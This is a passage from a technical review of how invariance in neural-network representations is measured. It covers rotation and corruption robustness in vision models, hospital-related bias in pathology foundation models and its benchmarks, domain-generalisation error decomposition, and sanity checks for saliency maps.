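Biscione and Bowers tested whether invariance extends to object classes that a network has not seen. They trained seven standard networks on computer-rendered objects from ten classes, once with random alterations of one type and once without, and tested them on ten other classes. The alterations were rotation, scaling, shifting, and changes in brightness, contrast or viewpoint. Networks trained with an alteration had high adjusted invariance to it on the new classes. In networks trained without it, the similarity between representations of the original and altered images fell sharply even after small alterations. Training on one alteration did not produce invariance to another, except between brightness and contrast. A model's invariance to rotation is therefore little evidence that it is invariant to lighting.

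Another test checked whether the networks could match an altered view of an object to the correct one of five other pictures, by choosing the picture with the most similar representation. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Networks trained on the relevant alteration were right about 90% of the time, or 70% for viewpoint, and five training objects per class were enough to reach this accuracy.

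The result of this choice test depends on how much the similarities vary, which the averages don't show. In the example with I = 0.95 and U = 0.93, suppose that individual similarities follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.02. The rotated copy then scores higher than a given unrelated object 76% of the time, an AUC of 0.76. With a standard deviation of 0.002, it would do so almost every time. A low adjusted score therefore does not prove that the object's identity is lost, and it helps to report the AUC alongside it.

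Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, set out to measure invariance separately from accuracy. Their score for a representation is

E = (1/M) × (1/(|D| |G|)) Σ_{x∈D} Σ_{g∈G} ‖φ(gx) − φ̄(x)‖

where D is a set of pictures, G is the set of eight rotations in steps of 45°, and φ̄(x) is the average representation of x over all eight. M is the average distance between the representations of different pictures. Zero means exact invariance. If the rotated copies of a picture were as scattered as unrelated pictures, E would be about √(7/16), or 0.66, because the distances in the sum run to an average rather than between pairs.

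Dividing by M is necessary because the scale of a representation is arbitrary. Multiplying every number in it by 10 and dividing the last layer's weights by 10 leaves the model's output unchanged but makes all the raw distances ten times larger.

High accuracy on a test set is a poor guide to how invariant a representation is. Kvinge and colleagues compared ordinary networks trained on rotated digits with networks that have rotation built into their layers. Both kinds exceeded 98% accuracy, but their invariance differed. In another experiment, on overhead pictures of ships, networks trained from scratch had more rotation-invariant representations than networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, though the pretrained networks tended to be slightly more accurate.

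Kvinge and colleagues tested whether learned invariance extends to out-of-distribution data, meaning pictures unlike those in training. They took networks trained on digits and showed them noisy, blurred and inverted digits, handwritten characters from other scripts, and small grey photographs. The trained networks' representations were still far more invariant to rotation than those of untrained networks, and networks with built-in rotation did only slightly better than ordinary ones. The researchers call this a mild generalisation. They warn that on pictures very far from the training data, a model may look invariant merely because it is insensitive to its input.

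For example, when they measured invariance by the final label probabilities, the *untrained* networks scored as the most invariant. This is probably collapse again, since the output of an untrained network barely depends on the picture. The output score has no counterpart to M to correct for this.

### Layers and distances

A tester has to choose which layer to compare, and earlier work gives no simple rule for where invariance will appear. Goodfellow and colleagues found more invariance in deeper layers. Quiroga and colleagues found that training on altered images increased invariance mostly in the fully connected layers near the output. *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bunne, Rahmann and Wolf, 2018) describes work by Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi in which invariance to rotation, rescaling and flips peaked in the middle layers. These studies used different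 networks and measures, so their results do not necessarily conflict. Quiroga and colleagues also trained thirty copies of the same network from different random weights and found almost the same pattern across layers each time, but the pattern changed with the dataset and the type of alteration.

Exact invariance at one layer carries over to all later ones, but approximate invariance may not, because later layers can magnify a small difference. A tester who wants to reuse a representation should therefore measure invariance at the layer that feeds the new classifier.

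The choice of distance can reverse a ranking. Kvinge and colleagues found that their networks with built-in rotation were more invariant than ordinary networks by straight-line distance, but less invariant by cosine similarity with a baseline. They were again more invariant by cosine similarity without the baseline. One explanation the researchers offer is that ordinary networks spread different pictures further apart, which improves the ratio even if rotated copies stay no closer together. It therefore seems sensible to report I and U separately as well as the adjusted score.

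The two measures differ most clearly when brightness changes. If a brighter picture doubles every activation, from (1, 2) to (2, 4), the cosine similarity is 1 but the straight-line distance is √5. Biscione and Bowers obtained lower invariance with straight-line distance and prefer cosine similarity. Whether the doubling matters depends on how the representation is used. A last layer without constant terms would give the same label, though with different confidence.

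### Current vision models

Liu and colleagues tested six models from two families, CLIP and Meta's DINOv2, which learns from pictures without labels. They applied nine common alterations, including JPEG compression, blur, fog and changes of contrast, each at five strengths. They scaled each representation to length 1. One of their measures is the radius r of the smallest ball that contains the representations of all versions of a picture. The radius is 0 when all the representations are identical, and its maximum is 1.

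For JPEG compression, the average radius was 0.038 for the large DINOv2 model and 0.084 for a CLIP model of the same size. For defocus blur, the order reversed: 0.146 for DINOv2 and 0.108 for CLIP. Because the ranking depends on the alteration, a claim that a model is "robust" needs to be specific to an alteration. Vision transformers were consistently more stable than the older convolutional design. Larger CLIP models were generally less stable than smaller ones, but the larger DINOv2 model was more stable than the smaller one.

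Liu and colleagues conclude that the models are generally not robust, but the radii alone hardly establish this. Two points in a ball of radius r are at most 2r apart, so the cosine similarity between any two versions of an image is at least 1 − 2r², which is 0.957 when r = 0.146. If unrelated pictures had a similarity of 0.30, the adjusted invariance would be at least 0.94, but if they had a similarity of 0.93, the lower bound would be only 0.39. The measure does not distinguish these cases because it compares the versions with points spread evenly over a sphere, not with unrelated pictures.

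The accuracy figures are better evidence. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, fell from 68.4% to 67.3% under contrast changes, 60.1% under defocus blur and 59.0% under glass blur. A classifier on the largest DINOv2 model fell from 86.6% to 82.2% at worst. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew, so for these alterations the change in representation predicted the loss of accuracy.

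*Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP* (2025) reports that brightness, contrast and horizontal flips barely changed the representations of a smaller CLIP model, while noise affected them differently from the other alterations. In the study by Liu and colleagues, noise lowered CLIP's accuracy by only 2.4 points, much less than blur did. Such rankings depend on how strong the tester makes each alteration, and there is no natural way to equate a noise level with a blur radius.

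Rotation remains difficult. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, rotated printed and handwritten characters and found that the similarity between the original and rotated representations stayed high up to about 30° and then fell, most steeply for DINOv2. It fell less for the image encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that answers questions about pictures. Yet when they showed the full model two printed letters and asked whether rotating the first could give the second, it answered yes for only 2% of the pairs where this was true. They infer that the encoder keeps the invariance and that the language part of the model loses the signal.

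That inference may be right, but it needs a baseline. All these pictures show dark strokes on a white background, so the encoder may also give two different letters a high similarity. If it does, the information needed to match a letter with its rotated copy may already be weak in the encoder. Comparing each letter with rotated copies of other letters would help decide between the two explanations.

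*Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) is more positive about what vision models can do, but success also depended on the architecture, training method and layer depth. Larger rotations were harder.

### From representation to prediction

The size of a change in the representation does not determine whether the prediction changes. Suppose a representation has two numbers and the label is the sign of the second. Going from (10, 0.5) to (10, −0.5) reverses the label, even though the cosine similarity is 0.995. The similarity falls to −0.995 if the representation instead goes from (10, 0.5) to (−10, 0.5), but the label stays the same. A baseline helps detect the first case if the first number is near 10 for every picture, because U will then also be high. It does not help if the first number varies widely between pictures.

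*What DINO saw* (2026) tests a simple classifier that labels each part of a picture using DINOv2's representation. Shifting a picture changes the information about position in that representation. However, when the researchers shifted the pictures, wrapping the edges around, the average IoU between predicted and true regions was 0.760, compared with 0.762 for unaltered pictures. They conclude that the classifier had largely learned to ignore position. Turning the pictures upside down reduced the score to 0.476, and a quarter turn to 0.456.

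Apparent invariance also depends on the task. Qwen2.5-VL-7B named the object correctly in all the photographs that Qiu and colleagues rotated by quarter and half turns, but it recognised only 19% of the true pairs as rotations of each other. Bunne and colleagues found that two older classifiers kept their predictions until an alteration passed a threshold. The threshold differed between classes, and for an orange, no rotation changed the prediction.

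Biscione and Bowers point out that a network may lose its invariance to position when it is retrained on new classes that are all shown in one position. A test of the original representation would then not reliably show whether the retrained one is invariant.

### Making the altered copy

This comparison assumes that the tester can change the nuisance and nothing else. Even rotation can change more than the angle. It can turn a 6 into a 9, so Kvinge and colleagues left out the nines. It also leaves blank corners in a rectangular picture, and a representation may change because of the corners rather than the angle. To avoid this, Kvinge and colleagues put a circular mask over every picture, and Qiu and colleagues used only quarter and half turns for photographs.

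The formula of Kvinge and colleagues also requires a set of alterations that can be combined and reversed like rotations, so it cannot be used for a change of background. Comparing I and U does not require this and works for any nuisance that a tester can edit. Where backgrounds can be swapped, the same before-and-after pairs can also test predictions. But a tester cannot turn a finished tissue slide into the version that another hospital would have prepared and scanned, so tests for hospital differences usually have to compare groups of different images.

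## Hospital differences in models of tissue images

Pathologists diagnose cancer by looking at thin slices of tissue, stained to make the cells visible. Laboratories vary in how they cut, stain and scan these slices, so scans from two hospitals can differ in colour and sharpness even when the tissue does not. The hospital is therefore a domain, and the stain and the scanner are nuisances. Much current work starts from a pathology foundation model, a large network trained on unlabelled tissue images. The model turns a small square of a scan, called a patch, into a representation. Researchers then train a last layer on that representation for their own task, such as telling tumour from normal tissue.

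If one hospital contributes mostly tumours and another mostly healthy tissue, the last layer can use the hospital as a shortcut. A tester usually has only a set of patches from each hospital to check whether the representation allows this.

### Comparing sets of patches

One option is a domain classifier, a simple classifier that predicts the hospital from the representation. The tester freezes the foundation model, trains the classifier on patches from some patients, and measures its accuracy on patches from other patients. If the representations have the same distribution at every hospital (the marginal sense of invariance), no classifier can beat always predicting the hospital with the most patches. Accuracy above that baseline means the representation contains information about the hospital.

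As with the two bird reserves, the accuracy can be high just because one hospital has a larger share of one class. Suppose the two hospitals contribute equal numbers of patches, and 50% of those from hospital A and 90% of those from hospital B show tumour. Guessing B for every tumour patch and A for every normal patch is then right 70% of the time. Running the test separately on tumour patches and normal patches removes this effect.

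Patches from one slide also resemble each other. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) used nine prostate slides from nine patients, all from the same hospital. A classifier could identify the slide for 81% to 90% of patches, depending on the foundation model, compared with 11% by chance. So if patches from one slide are in both the training and the test data, a domain classifier can identify the hospital by recognising the slide.

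Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two distributions without training a classifier. It needs a similarity k between representations, typically k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical representations and approaches 0 as they move apart. Let a and a′ be the representations of two random patches from hospital A, and b and b′ those of two random patches from hospital B. Then

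MMD² = E k(a, a′) + E k(b, b′) − 2 E k(a, b)

where E stands for the average over random draws. The value is large when patches resemble others from their own hospital more than patches from the other one. For example, let the representation be a single number, which is −1 or 1 with equal probability at A and always 0 at B. With σ = 1, the three averages are 0.568, 1 and 0.607, so MMD² is about 0.35. The mean is 0 at both hospitals, so a comparison of means would have found no difference.

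With this choice of k, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Two finite samples always differ a little, so the tester shuffles the hospital labels many times and checks whether the MMD with the real labels exceeds nearly all of the values with shuffled labels. The result also depends on σ. All pairs of patches look alike if σ is far larger than the typical distance between patches, and no pairs look alike if it is far smaller.

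The tester can also count how many of each patch's nearest neighbours (the patches with the most similar representations) come from the same hospital. Most recent work on pathology models uses this method.

### The Robustness Index

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public models. They chose five cancer types, each from a different organ, and five medical centres. Twenty of the 25 possible pairings of cancer and centre had data, and they took ten slides from each pairing and ten patches from each slide, or 2,000 patches in all. Their Robustness Index is

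R_k = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(yⱼ = yᵢ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(cⱼ = cᵢ)

where i runs over all patches, j runs over the k nearest neighbours of patch i by cosine similarity, y is the cancer type and c is the centre. The symbol 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. So the index divides the number of neighbours with the same cancer by the number from the same centre. De Jong and colleagues used k = 50, but ten neighbours of a single patch are enough to show the arithmetic:

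| | Same centre | Other centre |
|---|---|---|
| Same cancer | 4 | 1 |
| Other cancer | 3 | 2 |

Five neighbours share the cancer and seven share the centre, so this patch alone would give 5/7, or 0.71.

Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. Its predecessor Virchow and the model UNI2-h both scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored lowest, at 0.74. De Jong and colleagues take a score above 1 to mean that biology dominates. In their dataset, two random patches have a 21% chance of sharing a cancer type and the same chance of sharing a centre, so a representation that recorded neither would score 1. The index measures the balance between the two influences, not how strong either is. The four neighbours in the example that share both cancer type and centre count in both the numerator and the denominator, which also pulls the ratio towards 1.

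Domain classifiers show the strength of the hospital signal more directly. Logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum like an ordinary last layer, classified 93% to 99% of patches by centre correctly, though no centre supplied more than 25% of the patches. Accuracy for Phikon-v2 was 99.3% for the centre and 83% for the cancer type, and for Virchow2 it was 95.7% and 78.6%. An eleventh model, designed for robustness but trained on a small set of images of one tissue, gave 69% for the centre and only 49% for the cancer type, which puts it closer to a constant representation, one that carries no information about either.

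De Jong and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation but do not mention keeping all patches of a slide in the same fold. If they split a slide's patches across folds, some of the accuracy in predicting the centre may come from recognising slides.

De Jong and colleagues also traced individual errors made by a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each patch the most common cancer type among its neighbours. When the classifier is wrong, the misleading neighbours are those with the type it predicted. The researchers examined these neighbours for breast and colon cancer, the two types with patches from all five centres. If the centre made no difference, a fifth of the misleading neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. The share was higher for every model, and for Phikon-v2 it exceeded 95% among the closest neighbours. The researchers call misleading neighbours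 from the same centre "same-centre confounders".

For a nearest-neighbour classifier, this is good evidence that the centre affects predictions, because the classifier uses only the neighbours. It does not show how many errors would disappear if the centre had no influence. A patch that shows only connective tissue might be misclassified anyway, with the centre only determining which wrong neighbours are closest. A last layer with adjustable weights could also ignore the centre. To check this, the researchers looked at the patches that logistic regression got wrong, and found that the nearest-neighbour classifier had misclassified these more often because of same-centre neighbours. That fits their explanation, but some patches may be hard for any classifier.

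### PathoROB

The same group and others then built a larger benchmark, PathoROB. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that led the work, it covers about 100,000 patches, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. The researchers tested 20 models and could identify the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy. Larger models with more diverse training data did best on the benchmark, as did models that combine images with text reports.

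PathoROB's index leaves out the neighbours that share both class and hospital. Write SO for the number of neighbours with the same class from another hospital, and OS for those with another class from the same hospital. The index, as *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) gives it, is

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

For the ten neighbours in the table, this is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. The scale now runs from 0 to 1, so the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. Ebbert and Della Corte report a range of 0.463 to 0.877 for the 20 models.

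Those scores are averages over datasets, and the scores on individual datasets differ widely. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Phikon-v2 scored 0.77 on oesophageal cancer and 0.62 on a collection of several cancers, but 0.02 on Camelyon, a dataset of lymph nodes with and without breast cancer metastases. On Camelyon, almost every neighbour that matched in only one respect matched in hospital.

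The chance level also depends on the dataset. A representation without any information would score 0.5 on a dataset with two classes and two hospitals in equal numbers. With five hospitals it would score 0.8, because 40% of random patches would share only the class with a given patch and 10% only the hospital. A score of 0.6 would therefore be above chance on the first dataset and below chance on the second.

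Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that the index also leaves out many patches, because a patch contributes only if at least one of its k neighbours is of type SO or OS. On Camelyon, with k = 11, only 10% to 46% of patches met this condition, depending on the model. For most patches, all the close neighbours shared both class and hospital, and the first SO or OS neighbour typically appeared around rank 149. The index therefore compares models on different and sometimes small subsets of the data.

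For each patch, their alternative, CRoMa, compares the average distance to the five nearest patches of the same class from other hospitals with the average distance to the five nearest patches of another class from the same hospital. The result lies between −1 and 1, and is positive if the first distance is smaller. On Camelyon, 13 of the 20 models had a positive median, but every model had some patches with a negative value. These made up 9% of patches for the best model in this respect, GenBio-PathFM, and 99% for the worst, Hibou-L. A single average would have hidden the 9%, which matters if those patches come from an unusual kind of tumour.

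The study's most useful comparison shows that a representation can place tumours from different hospitals close together and still contain information that identifies the hospital. Virchow2 tied for the highest median CRoMa and had an RI of 0.81, yet a nearest-neighbour classifier correctly identified the hospital for 95.7% of patches.

Across the 20 models, the hospital was harder to identify from models with higher CRoMa (rank correlation −0.94). Some of this correlation comes from the method, because Grisi and colleagues identified the hospital from the nearest neighbours, which CRoMa also measures.

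### Fine-tuning against scanner and stain

Two studies from 2026 tried to improve existing models by training them a little further. Filiot and colleagues did this with ten models. All ten improved, and their average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2 rose from 0.47 to 0.81, and its score on Camelyon from 0.02 to 0.70, although none of the Camelyon hospitals had supplied images for the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning did not reduce average accuracy, at least on the benchmarks used. The average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and the average score on a set of whole-slide tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6.

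It is hard to say what produced the gain because, as of September 2026, the paper by Filiot and colleagues described neither its training data nor its training objective. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* points out this omission and offers a documented alternative, SPECTRA, which it applies to seven models.

SPECTRA uses PLISM, a dataset with matching images of tissue across different stains and scanners. Its makers cut thin neighbouring sections from a block holding 46 kinds of human tissue, stained them with 13 protocols and scanned each section on seven scanners. This produced 91 slides with 16,278 matching locations. Scans of the same section show the same cells, but images with different stains come from neighbouring sections, which have the same tissue but not quite the same cells.

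Each training step takes 900 locations under two conditions, where a condition is a combination of scanner and stain. Let sᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between location i under the first condition and location j under the second. Apart from some extra weights, the loss for location i is

−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ], with τ = 0.07

This loss is small when location i is much more similar to its own twin than to the 899 other locations. All the candidates come from the same scanner and stain, so recognising the scanner does not help to find the twin. Collapse does not help either, because it would give a loss of log 900, or about 6.8, the same as guessing.

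After fine-tuning, the PathoROB index rose by between 0.05 (Virchow2) and 0.37 (Phikon-v2). The researchers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, so these gains may be slightly inflated. A cleaner test used held-out scanners and stains, though the tissue itself had appeared in training. Each model had to find the matching image of a tissue patch among 256 candidates. When the scanner changed, the success rate rose from 75–98% to over 99%. When the stain changed, it rose from 56–83% to 88–93%. Accuracy on 38 slide-level tasks also improved for every model, but calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, got worse for several.

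### Where the error on a new hospital comes from

Earlier attempts to train for invariance went less well, and Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, worked out a way to see why. They measure four error rates:

- e′₀ is the model's error on the training domains.
- e′₁ is the lowest error on the new domains that any last layer could reach with this representation, if it could learn from their labels.
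- e′₂ is the error on the new domains of the best single last layer for all domains together.
- e′₃ is the model's actual error on the new domains.

Suppose these are 2%, 10%, 15% and 30%. The model's 30% error then has four parts. Two points are underfitting, since the model makes those errors even at the hospitals it was trained on. The next eight arise because the representation does not separate the classes at the new hospitals, so no last layer could avoid them. Another five arise because the classes are separable at each hospital but in different ways, so no single last layer can separate them at every hospital. The remaining 15 points come from the last layer, because training on the first hospitals did not find the one that works everywhere, although it exists.

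Galstyan and colleagues similarly measure invariance with domain classifiers. They record how much better than chance a classifier predicts the domain among the training domains, among all domains, and among all domains within each class. The domain classifier has the same form as the model's last layer, so it detects only information that the last layer could also use.

Their version of Colored MNIST has five domains. Every digit has its own colour within a domain, and the colours change between domains, so colour alone identifies the digit in training but not in new domains. Nearly all the methods, as well as ordinary training, produced representations in which the training domains could not be told apart. But the new domains were still easy to tell apart, and the error on them was usually above 80%, compared with 67% for guessing among the three digits. A plausible explanation is that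 the networks memorised which colour goes with which digit in each training domain. Their representations could then record only the digit and look the same across those domains, but the memorised pairings would not help with new colours.

The one exception was a method that penalises statistical dependence between representation and domain, using a measure related to MMD. At the right penalty strength, it reached invariance in all domains, and its error on new domains was 9%, the same as in training. With a stronger penalty, the representation collapsed and the training error rose.

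On Camelyon17, a benchmark version of the lymph node data with 450,000 patches from five hospitals, the hospitals by contrast became harder to distinguish during training. This happened even under ordinary training, and it included the unseen hospitals. After that, the largest part of the better models' error came from classes that the representation no longer separated at the new hospital. A model's invariance did not correlate with its error there.

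To test whether a richer representation would help, Galstyan and colleagues took a network trained on ordinary photographs, froze it, and trained only a last layer. Its error was 9.7% on one unseen hospital and 7.0% on the other, compared with 16.4% and 28.7% for a network trained on the tissue images from scratch. The hospitals were easy to tell apart in the frozen representation, so invariance is not necessary for good performance at a new hospital. The experiment does not show that invariance caused the earlier failures, because the frozen network also had a different architecture and far more varied training data. The researchers say the causal link is unclear.

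They also conclude that invariance is not sufficient, but this depends on which domains it covers. They prove that if a model makes no errors in training, and its representations have the same distribution within each class across both the training and new domains, it makes no errors in the new domains either. Nobody can check that second condition without data from the new hospital. A developer can enforce invariance across the training hospitals, but this guarantees little, as the offset example from Mahajan and colleagues showed earlier.

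### Two arguments from 2026

Even a representation that really is invariant may leave out useful information. Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization and How*, prove a version of this. Let X_s be features whose relation to the label Y is the same in every domain, and X_u features whose relation to Y varies but which add information in each. Then in every domain e,

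H_e(Y | X_s, X_u) < H(Y | X_s)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the label. Someone who discards X_u accepts a ceiling on performance.

The inequality compares the best possible predictors for each domain, but the best predictor for a new hospital is unknown when a model is first used there. Suppose the stable feature is right 80% of the time at both hospitals, the unstable feature is right 90% of the time at the first and 10% at the second, and their errors are independent. The best rule at the first hospital follows the unstable feature and is right 90% of the time. The best rule at the second predicts the opposite of the unstable feature and is also right 90% of the time. A model that uses the first rule at the second hospital is right only 10% of the time, while one that used the stable feature would be right 80% of the time.

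Diaz and colleagues train a network on both stable and domain-specific features, randomly hiding parts of the input so that the network cannot depend on the less stable, domain-specific features alone. The task was to outline organs and other structures in 3D scans. With half of the input channels hidden, the combined input scored higher than the stable features alone on five of six validation sets, compared with three of six without hiding. The domain-specific features therefore helped consistently only when the network was discouraged from using them as a shortcut.

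Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, also point out that a feature can be the same in every domain and contribute nothing to the prediction, for example because all the images went through the same preprocessing. Comparing distributions will not reveal this. They propose dividing the representation into segments and intervening on one at a time. A segment is necessary if replacing it with one from another image makes correct predictions wrong, and sufficient if the predictions stay correct when everything else is replaced.

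This works only if the segments correspond to something stable. If the numbers in a representation are mixed and the last layer undoes the mixing, every prediction stays the same, but the third number, for example, is now a different feature. Cheng and Li therefore require each segment to stand for the same factor in every domain, which is a strong assumption about a foundation model.

### Readable, used and harmful

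Results like these are easy to run together. A domain classifier can show that the hospital is readable from the representation. Whether a prediction uses the hospital is a question about the last layer as well. And whether accuracy falls at a new hospital depends on the patients and slides there too. Some simple cases, in which the representation records the tissue and sometimes the stain, show how the three can come apart:

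| Case | Hospital readable in training data | Prediction uses stain | Accuracy falls at new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stain recorded, but the last layer gives it zero weight | yes | no | no |
| Stain is a shortcut, and the new hospital has the same link between stain and tumour | yes | yes | no |
| Stain is a shortcut, and the link is reversed at the new hospital | yes | yes | yes |
| Stain not recorded, and the new hospital sees tumours that are harder to recognise | no | no | yes |

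A model's use of the stain may be harmless even when the stain varies freely, because the last layer may use the stain as a suppressor, as in the two-pixel example.

Real models also show that how easily a classifier can read the domain from a network is a poor guide to the network's performance. In *OOD-Probe*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) trained domain classifiers on networks from 22 training methods, most of them designed to generalise to new domains. The classifiers could almost always read the domain. On rotated digits, two methods reached 97% and 98% accuracy in new domains, although a classifier could identify the rotation from the last hidden layer with 55% accuracy for one and 26% for the other. On three of the four datasets, networks with more readable domains tended to do better in new domains.

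The prostate benchmark of Ebbert and Della Corte gives a similar result for tissue. Of seven models, HistoEncoder had the most readable slide identity (90%), but also the highest accuracy when grading tumours on a new slide (60%) and the smallest drop in accuracy from familiar slides. Virchow2's slide identity was among the least readable (81%), and its accuracy on a new slide was only 47%. HistoEncoder probably led because it had trained on prostate tissue, and nine slides are too few for a firm ranking. Still, the model with the least readable slide identity would have been a poor choice.

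To show that a classifier uses a nuisance, a tester has to change either the nuisance or the training data. If slides were scanned twice, as in PLISM, the tester can run the complete classifier on both scans and see whether its prediction changes. Otherwise, the tester can train a last layer on data where hospital and label are correlated, then test it on data where they are not. BIFOLD describes such a failure, in which a model had associated one hospital with healthy tissue and confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch from there as normal. Grisi and colleagues compared models and found that those with a higher median CRoMa lost less accuracy to shortcuts of this kind. The arrangement of neighbours is therefore a useful indicator of how easily a future last layer might pick up a shortcut, but not of whether an existing one has.

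Measuring the fall in accuracy requires labelled data from new hospitals, preferably several. On Camelyon17, Galstyan and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's accuracy at one unseen hospital and its accuracy at the other.

### Plots of representations

Papers on hospital differences often include a plot in which each dot is a patch, coloured by hospital. Two methods for drawing such plots are t-SNE and UMAP. A representation may have a thousand numbers or more, and these methods place the dots on a plane so that patches with similar representations mostly end up close together. The sizes of clusters and the distances between them mean little, and the plot can change with the settings and the random starting positions.

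De Jong and colleagues show a t-SNE plot of Phikon-v2 in which the patches cluster almost perfectly by medical centre, which agrees with the domain classifier. In BIFOLD's plots of part of Camelyon, Phikon-v2's patches separate by hospital, while Virchow2's separate mainly into tumour and normal and only secondarily by hospital. The hospital was still readable for 95.7% of Virchow2's Camelyon patches, so the plot can mislead viewers into thinking that the model has largely discarded this information.

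A classifier can detect a difference between hospitals that a plot doesn't show. Suppose a representation has 1,000 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and patches from hospital B average 0.1 higher on each number than patches from hospital A. A classifier that adds up all the numbers can tell the hospitals apart with 94% accuracy, because the small differences accumulate. But the typical distance between two patches is 44.7 within a hospital and 44.8 between hospitals, so near neighbours would come from both, and a plot based on neighbours would probably show one mixed cloud.

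A plot with clear hospital clusters is better evidence, since it suggests that the hospital can be read from the representation. But the clusters may reflect different patients rather than different stains, and two hospitals can overlap because they use the same scanner. In a plot that Filiot and colleagues made with a simpler method, principal component analysis, the three Camelyon hospitals that share a scanner model form a single cloud. The plot also doesn't include the last layer or any accuracy figures, so it can't show that a prediction uses the hospital or that performance falls at other hospitals.

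Filiot and colleagues give numbers alongside their plot. They clustered the patches using the full representation instead of the two plotted dimensions, and measured how well the clusters matched the labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's clusters scored 0.46 for hospital and 0.00 for metastasis. Afterwards they scored 0.01 and 0.67. So the main grouping changed from hospital to tissue, but a domain classifier might still be able to identify the hospital from the fine-tuned representation.

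## Whether a saliency map depends on the model at all

A saliency map of a gull can fall neatly on the gull even if the map doesn't depend on the model. A tester can check for this by changing the model, for example by giving it random weights, and seeing whether the map changes too. If the map stays much the same with random weights, it reflects the photograph and provides no information about the model. The tester can't compare the map with a correct one instead, because nobody knows what the correct map is, and different methods often give different maps of the same prediction.

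Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used an edge detector to illustrate why a plausible saliency map might not depend on the model. An edge detector is a standard filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, and it uses no model or training data. On three test pictures, its output looked strikingly like some methods' saliency maps for Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. Edges often coincide with the features a person would expect a classifier to use, such as a bird's outline, so an edge map is easy to mistake for an explanation. Clark and colleagues include an edge filter as a baseline in their watermark experiment.

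### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests. The first goes as follows.

1. Compute the saliency map of a picture for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until no learned weights remain.

For Inception v3, this took 17 steps. The researchers also tested a small convolutional network and a fully connected one on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST). Randomising one layer at a time and leaving the rest intact gave similar results.

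For the second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 8, and trained a new network until it gave the shuffled label for over 95% of the training pictures. The network could do this only by memorising the labels, and it did no better than guessing on new pictures. The researchers then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

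They measured similarity in four ways. The first two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare how two maps rank the pixels by score, one using signed scores and the other absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares average level, contrast and pattern in small windows. The fourth compares the directions of local edges. All four were close to zero between a gradient map and random noise.

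Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Guided backpropagation makes cleaner-looking maps by setting negative gradient values to zero whenever the gradient passes backwards through a ReLU, a unit that outputs zero for any negative input.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map changes | map changes |
| Grad-CAM | map changes | map changes and becomes more broken up |
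| Guided backpropagation | almost no change | some change, but the digit still stands out |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | object still visible; signs change | digit still visible; signs change |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, also failed. Adebayo and colleagues counted the gradient and Grad-CAM as passing, although by SSIM Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. They also found that, for a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps with trained weights and with random ones.

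### Why the picture shows through

Gradient × input can look the same after the network has lost everything it learned. Suppose that 80% of a picture is black, with value zero, and the other pixels are equally bright. If two networks have random, unrelated gradients, both their maps are zero on every black pixel and non-zero on every bright one. The rank correlation between the maps' absolute values is 0.98, because both maps rank every bright pixel above every black one. The correlation between their signed values is 0. Adebayo and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. For gradient × input and integrated gradients, the correlation of absolute values stayed high, while the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

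Edges can appear without any such multiplication. Suppose the input is a row of six pixels, 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, and the network has one kind of unit, which subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour and passes on the result if it is positive. The output is the sum over all units. Only the unit at the boundary is active, so the gradient is −1 and 1 on the two pixels beside the boundary and zero elsewhere. The map therefore acts as an edge detector even though the network was never trained. Adebayo and colleagues make the same argument for a 3 × 3 filter and suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

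### How the task affects the result

Integrated gradients does better if we keep the signs of its attributions, as Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the method's inventors, pointed out in a reply to an early version of the work. This is a fair defence of the method, but a weaker defence of a reviewer who looks only at which pixels are bright.

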